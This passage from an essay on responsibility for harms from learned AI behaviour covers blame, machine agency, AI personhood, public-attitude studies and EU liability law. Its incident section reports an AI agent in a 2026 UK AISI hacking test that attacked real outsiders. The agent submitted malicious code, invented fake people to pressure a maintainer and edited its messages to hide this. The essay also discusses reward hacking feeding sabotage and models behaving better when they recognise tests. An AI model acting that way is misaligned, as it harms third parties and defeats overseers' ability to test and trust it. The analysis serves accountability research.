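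(1 − f)ᵐ

A developer who fails to notice a common habit usually hasn't looked at the clips, because even a small sample is likely to show it. If 30 percent of clips show the habit, a reviewer who watches ten has a 97 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If only 1 percent do, the reviewer has to watch about 300 for a 95 percent chance.

Rare habits are harder to find. If 1 clip in 10,000 shows a car passing a stopped school bus, a reviewer needs to watch about 30,000 clips for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Watching also doesn't help when the reviewer can't recognise the mistake, as when every radiologist overlooks the same tumour, or when lists of numbers generated by a model that prefers owls pass that preference on to another model. Reviewing the examples a system copies therefore lets people predict some of what it will learn, but not all of it.

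The robot dog discovered its gallop itself, so no reviewer could have found it in recordings of other dogs. But somebody decided to let the robot change its gait to improve its performance, and that person could have asked what other changes might improve it. Even when the data contains no early sign of a new behaviour, the reward often does.

A real gap in responsibility is most likely when a new kind of failure first appears, as when models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers. The gap lasts only until someone discovers the failure and tells others about it. People who run learning systems therefore have a duty to investigate surprises and publish them, because an unpublished failure will still surprise everyone else.

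### An attack during a test

In July 2026 an AI model attacked people who had nothing to do with its task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, had set agents a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. The tenth involved an OpenAI model.

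In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

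Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. UK AISI says the model was trying to complete its task and that the behaviour went further than the institute had anticipated. This is close to Sparrow's case, with Anthropic as the programmer and UK AISI as the commander.

UK AISI controlled the conditions of the test. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It didn't tell them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, but the model also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, but its general security monitoring raised the alarm, and staff stopped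 all the runs within an hour.

UK AISI also had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the behaviour began, it had reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. It admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The blogger Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters, though that is easier to say afterwards. UK AISI should have foreseen that an agent built to find ways into computers might go after the wrong ones if nothing stopped it, even if it couldn't have foreseen from cheating on tests that the agent would invent people to deceive a stranger.

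Anthropic controlled the training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to two failings that the company had already described in reports on earlier models: a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. That spring, Anthropic had found faults in more than 10 percent of its training tasks, including some that rewarded cheating. It froze changes for about a month to repair them, but its reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings, so faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

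Anthropic suspects that these faults contributed to the incidents but doesn't think they were the only cause. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models didn't misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic published this result only after the attack, so it can't count as a warning. But the company's 2025 study had already found that a model that learns to cheat may go on to commit sabotage. Anthropic therefore knew of the general danger and had tried to reduce it.

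Anthropic had also missed an earlier case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident in January 2026 in which an early version of another Claude model got into a real organisation's system without permission during a test. The circumstances were different because that model had been told it had no internet access. Anthropic found the incident only in August, when it searched its records more thoroughly. If it had looked in the spring, it could have warned the people who tested its models.

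### Could testing have predicted it?

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the attack for UK AISI without an internet connection. They took the model's notes from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 pieces added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When asked in a separate conversation, it generally answered that attacking would harm a real person.

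When the notes also included a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably find those three runs worrying. The drop from 25 to 3 also suggests that a plain instruction from UK AISI might have prevented most of this behaviour, although an instruction at the start of a task may not work the same way as one in the notes.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tried eight models in 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and six of the eight models did so at least occasionally. At Mythos 5's rate, five runs would be enough to detect the behaviour 99 percent of the time, since 0.4⁵ is about 0.01. But the researchers designed the exercises after the attack, and started each one with an account of failed attempts, which may have made misconduct more likely. To find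 this behaviour before July, Anthropic and UK AISI would have had to think of testing for it.

A developer who had only asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable would have got a reassuring answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition failed badly, because facts that should have stopped the model didn't. Their tracing condition came much closer to being met, because people at both organisations knew what the model could do and had the authority to change the training or the test.

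There was no culpability gap here, even though nobody could have predicted the particular attack. UK AISI was at fault for leaving a capable hacking agent unwatched on the open internet, and Anthropic for letting reviewers approve faulty training tasks, if those tasks did contribute. Neither organisation seems to have been indifferent to safety, since UK AISI quickly stopped the runs and published what had happened, and Anthropic had spent months repairing its training.

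The incident fits the active responsibility gap better. UK AISI had relied on the model's training to keep it within bounds, and Anthropic admits that its security work had overlooked tests run by outside organisations, so each had left part of the job to the other. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which puts that duty clearly on the tester.

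There is also some public accountability, but it is limited. Järviniemi and colleagues think training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They call their evidence indirect because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. The maintainer certainly can't settle what the training contributed if a government institute working closely with the developer can't.

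Learned behaviour may be getting harder to predict. Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders far less often in the simulations, but they were also much better at recognising when they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. The rule that 3,000 clean trials mean a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 depends on a system behaving in use as it does in trials. If a model behaves better because it has recognised a test, its clean record is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and a developer who knows this can't use that record as an excuse.

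## Can the machine itself bear the blame, and do people blame it anyway?

Anthropic called Mythos 5's attack dishonest, a word people normally use to blame each other. Nobody says that about a faulty brake pipe, but a system that makes plans, invents people and hides what it did looks much more like a wrongdoer. If it is one, the machine itself might bear part of the blame for its learned behaviour.

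### What a fit target of blame needs

According to Brey (2014), definitions of a moral agent tend to stress that it can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, that others expect it to meet moral standards, and that it is responsible for what it does. The last feature can't be used to decide whether a machine is responsible, because that would be circular. Most of the debate is about which abilities a moral agent needs. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), list more than twenty candidates, from planning to empathy, without claiming that all of them are necessary. The most important for blame are the abilities to understand reasons, to control one's own conduct and, less certainly, to suffer.

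Today's chatbots can explain why it is wrong to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code, but that may only show that they have learned what people write about this. In the re-created attack, Mythos 5 carried on even though it could say, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. A person who knows that an act is wrong and does it anyway ordinarily deserves blame, so this doesn't excuse the model. But blame also requires that the knowledge be able to influence the behaviour. Mythos 5 responded much more to a written instruction not to attack than to the facts that made attacking wrong, as a well-trained dog might. One model's behaviour in one scenario can't show that no learned system responds to moral reasons, but it is a good reason not to take a chatbot's moral explanations at face value.

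Control is harder to judge because engineers and philosophers use the word "autonomous" differently. Engineers mean that a system can perceive, act and learn without an operator. Hakli and Mäkelä explain that philosophers usually mean something closer to self-government, which includes examining one's own desires and values and changing them if they seem wrong. A chatbot can write a criticism of its own values, but if its weights are frozen, the criticism doesn't change them, and only the developer can decide to retrain it. Matthias's lift controller does change itself, but always to shorten waiting times, and it cannot evaluate whether that goal is worthwhile.

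### Does blame need someone to punish?

Sparrow argues that a machine can't be held responsible, because holding someone responsible only makes sense if it makes sense to punish or reward them, and he thinks robots can't suffer. Suppose a court orders the army to delete the software of an aircraft that bombed surrendering soldiers. Deletion would prevent another attack, but the aircraft would lose nothing that matters to it, and the soldiers' families would see it as the withdrawal of a faulty product rather than a punishment.

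Reinforcement learning can correct a machine, but it doesn't supply the deserved suffering that retributive punishment is supposed to inflict. If a robot gets a reward of −1 for hitting a wall, training changes its weights so that it hits walls less often, but nobody has shown that this hurts the robot. In one respect this correction works better than prison, because an engineer can install the corrected weights in every copy of the robot.

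How much a machine's inability to suffer matters depends on what blame is. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reviews several accounts. Some philosophers think blame is a judgement that a person has behaved badly or shown ill will, which someone can make without feeling anything. Others think it consists of emotions such as resentment, or that its purpose is to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. Blaming a machine that can't feel anything is pointless if the purpose is remorse, but the inability to suffer matters much less if blame is a judgement. People blame long-dead dictators who can no longer be punished, although a defender of Sparrow could reply that those dictators were once able to suffer. Sparrow's objection is therefore a good one against punishing machines, but it can't settle by itself whether a machine could do wrong, which depends more on whether the machine understands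 reasons and controls what it does.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate accountability from responsibility. In their sense, an agent can be accountable if it is a source of good or evil. It qualifies as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can act without a prompt and can change the rules it acts by, even if it has no intentions or feelings. A rescue dog that finds a missing child is a source of good, even if it has no idea of duty. If an artificial agent does harm, people can modify it, disconnect it or delete it without settling which human is responsible. Floridi calls this approach "mind-less morality" in a later paper, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*.

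Kenneth Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009) holds that anything subject to moral standards is accountable for meeting them, and that this accountability is what moral responsibility means. Himma is closer to ordinary usage, in which an accountable person has to answer for what they did. Floridi and Sanders are right that a bank can identify a trading program as the source of a loss and switch it off before anyone knows who was at fault. But engineers did that with faulty machines long before anyone called a machine accountable. The word is also risky, because if a bank announced that it had held the program accountable, its customers might think the matter was closed.

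### Values that somebody else put there

If someone argues that a robot can't be responsible because it lacks some ability, a roboticist can almost always promise to build that ability into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume, for the sake of argument, that engineers have built a robot with every ability a moral agent needs, including consciousness. They argue that the way the robot got those abilities might still prevent it from being responsible.

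They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth, who is just as talented, has thought about her life carefully and values many other things more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. According to Mele, Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds match in every relevant way. Applied to robots, the argument runs:

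1. A value isn't truly an agent's own if the agent can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to be in that position.
2. Engineers give a robot some of its values, and the robot can't get rid of them.
3. Those values are therefore not the robot's own.
4. The robot's responsibility for actions that stem from them is therefore undermined.

People don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, but is still able to change. After a few years he begins to doubt what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist.

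They don't think the ability to learn makes the robot responsible. It needs a goal before it can learn anything, such as a reward to maximise. Somebody has to program that goal, and everything the robot learns afterwards depends on it. This describes the lift controller well, since it keeps pursuing its reward in use, but it describes a chatbot less well. The developer uses the reward during training, and the finished chatbot may have picked up something quite different, such as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. Nobody programmed the attitudes that a model absorbs from millions of writers, either. The argument can still hold, because Mele's definition doesn't require the source of a value to be a person. A chatbot didn't arrange to have its habits and can't remove them, wherever they came from.

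But then the argument depends mostly on the robot's inability to change its values, and much less on the fact that somebody engineered them. A system that could reconsider any of its values, and retrain itself to drop one it had come to think was wrong, would resemble the mercenary much more than Beth. It's hard to see why its origins in a laboratory should excuse it. Developers have good reason not to build such a system, because it could also drop the values that keep it safe. So whether machines can ever be fairly blamed may depend partly on what developers choose to let them change.

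Excusing the machine doesn't automatically make its developer blameworthy, because the developer's blame depends on what they could have foreseen. Beth's dean knew exactly which values the brainwashers were installing, but a developer may not know what a model has learned.

*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) argues that a robot that can't be a moral agent can't be partly responsible either. The paper is answering philosophers who suggest that a person and a robot working together form a "hybrid agent" and that the robot carries part of that agent's responsibility. If the paper is right, saying that a surgeon was 90 percent to blame for a mistake and the surgical robot 10 percent makes no more sense than assigning 10 percent of the blame to the scalpel.

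### Making the machine a legal person

Courts have long dealt with things that can't feel guilty. A company can own property and owe damages, and in some countries a court can arrest a ship. The law could likewise treat a machine as a person to make sure someone pays, without deciding that the machine deserves blame.

The "electronic persons" that the European Parliament raised as a long-term option in 2017 belong to this tradition. At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would have had this status, and they would have had to make good any damage they caused. The Parliament also listed more conventional options, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register linking each robot to its fund. Under one option, manufacturers, programmers, owners and users could limit their liability by paying into a fund. The Parliament didn't want the law to restrict compensation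 for personal injury merely because a robot had caused it, so these limits would have applied mainly to property damage.

Suppose a robot with a fund of €50,000 burns down a warehouse worth €400,000. If the owner can claim only from the robot, they lose €350,000, and the manufacturer has limited its liability to the €50,000 in the fund. If the owner can claim the rest from the manufacturer, they could probably have claimed the full amount from it anyway, so the robot's legal personality has added very little. A fund is most useful when the manufacturer is bankrupt or nobody can identify it, but insurance can cover those cases too.

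More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics opposed electronic personality for robots in a 2018 open letter to the European Commission. They thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do and owed too much to science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model, because treating robots as natural persons would imply human rights, while companies and trusts have people behind them who direct them. The last point is strong, because a fine influences a company through directors who can read the judgment and shareholders who lose money. Fining a robot changes nobody's behaviour unless some person bears the cost.

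In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind revive the idea for a harder case. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. It runs for years after its owner dies, then harms someone, and there is no owner left to sue. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and, if nobody pays, sell it and give the money to the victim. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's funds or withdraw a registration it needs to do business.

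They don't claim that such an agent is conscious or truly a person. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so a society could make an agent liable to sanctions without giving it a vote. They considered requiring every AI to have a human or corporate sponsor instead, but think this would fail too often because sponsors die, hide or argue that they couldn't foresee what the agent would do. One of their suggestions comes from Roman law. A slave owner could give a slave a fund for doing business, called a *peculium*, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. An AI agent might similarly have to hold capital or insurance.

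Arresting a ship works because a ship is valuable and there is only one of it. Leibo and colleagues admit that an AI agent might copy itself and get new credentials, so their scheme also needs registers, deposits and identities that are hard to fake. Companies that supply the underlying models would have to check an agent's credentials before serving it. Ordinary companies would then be doing much of the enforcement, and a regulator can already find and fine them. Requiring them to cut off unregistered agents might achieve a good deal without creating a new kind of legal person.

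If the owner is dead, seizing the agent's fund still helps the victim, so the proposal has some merit as a way to compensate people. But seizing the fund doesn't make the agent blameworthy. The owner set up a program to earn money indefinitely, without arranging a way to stop it, and could have seen the danger.

### Whom people blame

Many people blame machines anyway. Stuart and Kneer cite experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60 to 70 percent of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms.

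In their own experiment, 513 people in the United States each read one of twelve versions of a short story about Jarvis, who uses a new fertiliser on a potato field. The fertiliser pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that "can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and the weather either made it harmless or left many people ill. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

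Ratings of blame and wrongness depended much more on whether Jarvis knew of the pollution than on what kind of agent Jarvis was. Stuart and Kneer measured this with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains after setting aside the variation explained by the other factors. For blame, the figure was 22 percent for knowledge and 4 percent for the kind of agent. For wrongness, it was 19 percent and 0.1 percent. Participants were about as willing to agree that the robot "knew" of the pollution as they were for the human, and they didn't switch to weaker wording such as "had information" when they had the chance.

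This is less surprising than it sounds, because the participants had read in the story that the robot knew. They also rated only Jarvis, so the experiment can't show whether they would have blamed the robot's manufacturer more.

Stuart and Kneer also found that people blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when it did no harm. They suggest that real harm makes people look for a human culprit. If developers train a system on what people say about it, the system could learn this mistake from them and prefer greater risks, because it would receive less criticism after a disaster than after a narrow escape. But the evidence is thin. The difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and was not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078).

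In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) tested how calling equipment a robot affects how much people blame it for an accident. They showed 145 people descriptions of accidents in 24 settings, such as a car worker impaled in the shoulder by a metal rod. Some versions called the equipment an "autonomous fabrication robot" and others, otherwise identical, called it a "fabrication machine". The robot label raised blame for the equipment by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.35 in a second study of 143 people. An earlier experiment by Kim and Hinds, described in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), found that people gave an autonomously behaving robot more blame or credit even when its autonomy hadn't directly contributed to the task.

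Blaming the robot didn't reduce the blame people gave the humans in Dawtry and Callan's studies. Blame for the manager in charge of safety differed by only 0.03 points between the two labels. In a third study, 282 people read about a military robot whose gunfire killed a girl. They gave a more sophisticated robot 3.5 points of blame and a simpler one 3.0, a small to moderate difference (0.33 standard deviations). The commanding officer got about 5.0 in both cases.

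Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people shift blame from companies to AI. In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents and divided up the responsibility. On average they gave the programmer 40 percent, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI 8. People who rated the AI one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much it seemed to have a mind gave it about 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company 3.0 less.

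The third study tested cause and effect. In the story, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Half of the 101 participants read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. The average shares, in percent, were:

| Blamed party | AI without a personality | AI called Tony |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Company's AI management team | 31.0 | 30.1 |
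| Programmer | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Company | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| Government | 11.2 | 11.1 |

The company's share fell by about six points, but the total was fixed, so a larger share for the AI had to reduce someone else's. In the second study, 163 people rated each party separately, with no fixed total. A human-like description again increased blame for the AI, from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale, but the ratings for the company and the programmer didn't fall. In the third study, Joo also used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. With the usual two-tailed tests, neither the increase in blame for the AI nor the decrease for the company would have been significant. The evidence that people blame a human-like AI more is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they blame its maker less.

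A company can try this tactic just by giving its product a name and a friendly personality, which many already do for commercial reasons. California bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy in court, but customers may still blame the AI instead of the company.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame can shift between humans and machines. Their three studies, with 628 participants in total, described humans and machines that each acted independently in driving, medicine and war. People blamed whichever one broke a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

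This seems to conflict with Dawtry and Callan's results, but the humans had different jobs. If a driver and a self-driving car each make a mistake, one mistake can make the other look less important. A safety manager is there to prevent the machine from hurting anyone, so the machine's failure doesn't excuse the manager. Developers are more like the safety manager, which suggests the public may keep blaming them even when it also blames the AI. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

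*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes two experiments, with 200 people each, about bail decisions based on real cases from Florida. Either an AI or a human advised on the decision or made it. Participants blamed the AI and the human to a similar degree and held them similarly liable. They expected both to justify their decisions, but gave the human more of the forward-looking duties, such as protecting the defendant's rights. People may be willing to blame an AI for past mistakes without wanting to put it in charge of preventing future ones.

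None of the studies by Stuart and Kneer, Dawtry and Callan, Joo, and Lima and colleagues compared a machine that had learned its behaviour with one that followed written rules. One of Joo's stories came close. It describes a photo app that labels a man's Black friends as gorillas, and it explains that the app learned from examples. Participants could blame the AI, the programmer, the company or the government, but not the people who had chosen or labelled the examples. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the public would judge a trainer differently from a programmer.

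### The wish to punish and the person nearest the machine

Even full compensation may leave victims unsatisfied if they want someone to suffer for what happened. John Danaher called this problem the retribution gap in 2016. He argued that people who see a serious harm look for someone who deserves punishment, and that robots will cause more of the harm as they do more of the work. But a robot can't deserve punishment, and if its makers did nothing bad enough to deserve it either, people have no proper target for their wish to punish.

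Danaher warned that such gaps could lead to scapegoating and even vigilantism, according to an earlier version of Stuart and Kneer's paper. Danaher also saw a possible benefit, since a society that keeps failing to find someone to punish might come to rely less on retribution. Scapegoating is the more pressing concern, because a company under pressure has an incentive to blame a junior employee, and a strong public wish to punish someone doesn't make that employee guilty. Many of these accidents also leave no such gap, because somebody skipped a test or ignored a warning and deserves blame.

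The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall instead on the nearest human operator, even when that person had limited control over the system. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator absorbs blame in a way that protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. A few historical cases can't show how often this happens, but they illustrate how an operator can end up blamed for being visible, having a name and being the last person who could have done something.

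Rafaela Vasquez was in that position on the night of 18 March 2018, behind the wheel of a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Vasquez's job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at a mobile phone.

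The board also found serious faults in the car and at the company. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path properly. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crossing. When it identified a collision risk, 1.2 seconds before the impact, a rule that Uber had added to avoid false alarms delayed any braking by a second. Uber had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The company had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

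Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez shares the blame, because the operator's job was to watch the road. But people are bad at staying alert while a machine does nearly everything correctly, and Uber could have planned for that. Several of the car's faults also came from deliberate design decisions rather than from the unpredictable results of learning. The people who left one operator alone in the car, with the Volvo's emergency braking switched off, had far more control over the car's weaknesses than the operator did.

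## What does the law say about harm done by learned behaviour?

After the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, a criminal court put Rafaela Vasquez on probation, and Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family. A criminal case depends on showing that a person did something seriously wrong, whereas a civil case only decides who must pay for a harm. Most legal disputes about learned behaviour are civil, and a victim can often win without showing who taught the machine to do what it did.

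### Carelessness, defects and employees

Negligence is the part of civil law closest to ordinary blame. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the injury by failing to meet it. According to the California Legislature's summary of existing law, people in the state are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". A developer might fail to meet the duty by collecting bad demonstrations, writing a reward carelessly or skipping a test.

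In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a firm has sold 10,000 home robots, and retraining them to drop a dangerous habit would cost €100,000. Otherwise one robot in 1,000 will injure someone, at an average cost of €30,000. The expected loss is 10 × €30,000, or €300,000, so the firm should retrain the robots. But if nobody could have imagined the habit, nobody could have estimated P, and the claim may fail because the harm wasn't foreseeable. Courts seldom have such tidy numbers anyway.

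Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect in its robot even if it was careful at every step. The claimant still has to prove the defect, and a car that misreads one stop sign in ten million may not have one. Learned behaviour is also rarely a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the intended design. A cracked brake pipe differs from the pipe the engineers designed, but a car that rolls through stop signs may have exactly the same weights as every other car in the fleet. The argument will then usually be about the design, which includes the choice of training data and tests.

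Under the rules on employers' liability, a company is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the company did nothing wrong. If a salaried labeller carelessly marks a hundred stop signs as billboards and a car trained on those labels later runs a stop sign, anyone injured can sue the employer. The rule requires a human employee who did something wrong, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot's own mistakes. It also doesn't usually cover independent contractors, which many annotators are. The claimant then has to argue, often more accurately, that the developer itself was careless in choosing the contractor, writing the instructions or checking the labels.

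Negligence law doesn't exempt annotators, but a claimant's lawyer has little reason to sue one. The lawyer would have to prove that the annotator's labels changed the system's behaviour, and the methods for tracing behaviour to single examples are too unreliable for that. The annotator may never have known what the labels were for and probably couldn't pay much, while the developer has the money, the insurance and the records. An annotator who sabotaged the data would be an exception, although the developer would be more likely than the victim to sue.

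### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It is meant to adapt those rules to "the digital age and the circular economy", according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The old rules still apply to earlier products, so courts will use both for years.

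Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, or is supplied by subscription. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for the software's defects.

Under the directive, information isn't a product. The recitals, which explain the directive's articles and guide courts in reading them, give media files and e-books as examples of information. A firm that sells only labelled pictures could therefore argue that it sells information and isn't a manufacturer. The developer that trains a model on those pictures can't make that argument, because the recitals list AI systems as software.

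The directive doesn't list annotators among those a victim can sue. It lists manufacturers of products and components, importers, manufacturers' representatives and, in some circumstances, warehousing firms, distributors and online marketplaces. An annotator's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, because Article 13 leaves that amount unchanged when someone else's act contributed to the harm. A victim could in theory still sue the annotator under national negligence law, which applies alongside the directive.

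### Products that keep learning

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer who gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm.

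Matthias thought that being unable to predict a learning machine's behaviour was a reason not to hold its manufacturer responsible. The recital treats that unpredictability as something the manufacturer chose to build in. The recital can't replace Article 7, though, so the claimant still has to prove that the product was less safe than people could expect. Under recital 31, a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in its warnings.

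Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence would be very generous for a machine that learns in use, and Article 11 removes it where the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, and recital 50 specifically mentions machine-learning algorithms. So if a robot learns a dangerous behaviour in its third year and the manufacturer can still update it, the manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

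If a manufacturer gave up the ability to send updates, it would be selling a learning machine that nobody could correct, and a court might well consider that a defect in the design.

Another defence leaves a small gap in compensation. The manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company knew, so a developer can't benefit from failing to read the research. For example, Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on insecure code can lead it to give malicious advice about other subjects. A developer could have argued in 2024 that nobody knew this, but one who sells such a model in 2027 can't.

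The relevant knowledge also includes what emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product. If a system learned to read scans from radiologists who all overlooked the same rare tumour, its developer might rely on this defence at first, but probably not after a hospital had published the biopsy results. Member states may remove the defence for some products or keep existing laws that do so. The outcome of a claim over the same missed tumour could therefore differ between countries.

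Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period. Under recital 40, continuous learning can count as such a modification, so the manufacturer of a machine that keeps changing substantially could remain liable for longer. The recital also suggests that a model sold in November 2026 could come under the new rules if its developer substantially retrains it the following January.

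### Retraining someone else's model

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes a manufacturer itself. Where product safety law doesn't set its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two tests:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee;
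- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the risk.

Suppose a company takes a model built to answer questions about train tickets, fine-tunes it to recommend drug doses and sells it to clinics. It would probably meet both conditions. The company can still escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification didn't affect. This is much harder to prove for a neural network than for a car with new wheels and defective original brakes, because fine-tuning a network on one subject can change its answers on others.

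The original developer may remain liable too. A manufacturer's control includes modifications that it authorises, and a developer that runs a fine-tuning service and accepts customers' data for it has arguably authorised the result. The position is less clear when a developer releases weights for download. Under Recital 18, merely making it technically possible to combine a product with something else isn't consent, but a licence that expressly permits modification looks more like consent.

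If both companies are liable, the patient can demand the full amount from either, and the companies can argue afterwards about how to divide it. A trainer's involvement therefore gives the victim another defendant without reducing the claim against the first. The supplier of a component, such as a model inside someone else's product, isn't liable if the fault lies in that product's design or in the instructions its manufacturer gave.

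The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems but doesn't compensate victims, uses a different test for general-purpose models. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes its "provider", with duties such as documentation, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Very little fine-tuning uses anywhere near that much. Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, a company will take on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies such a system, puts its own name on one or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

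The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o give malicious answers. A company that did this by accident and sold the model could be a manufacturer under the liability directive but have none of a model provider's duties under the AI Act.

### Proving what a model learned

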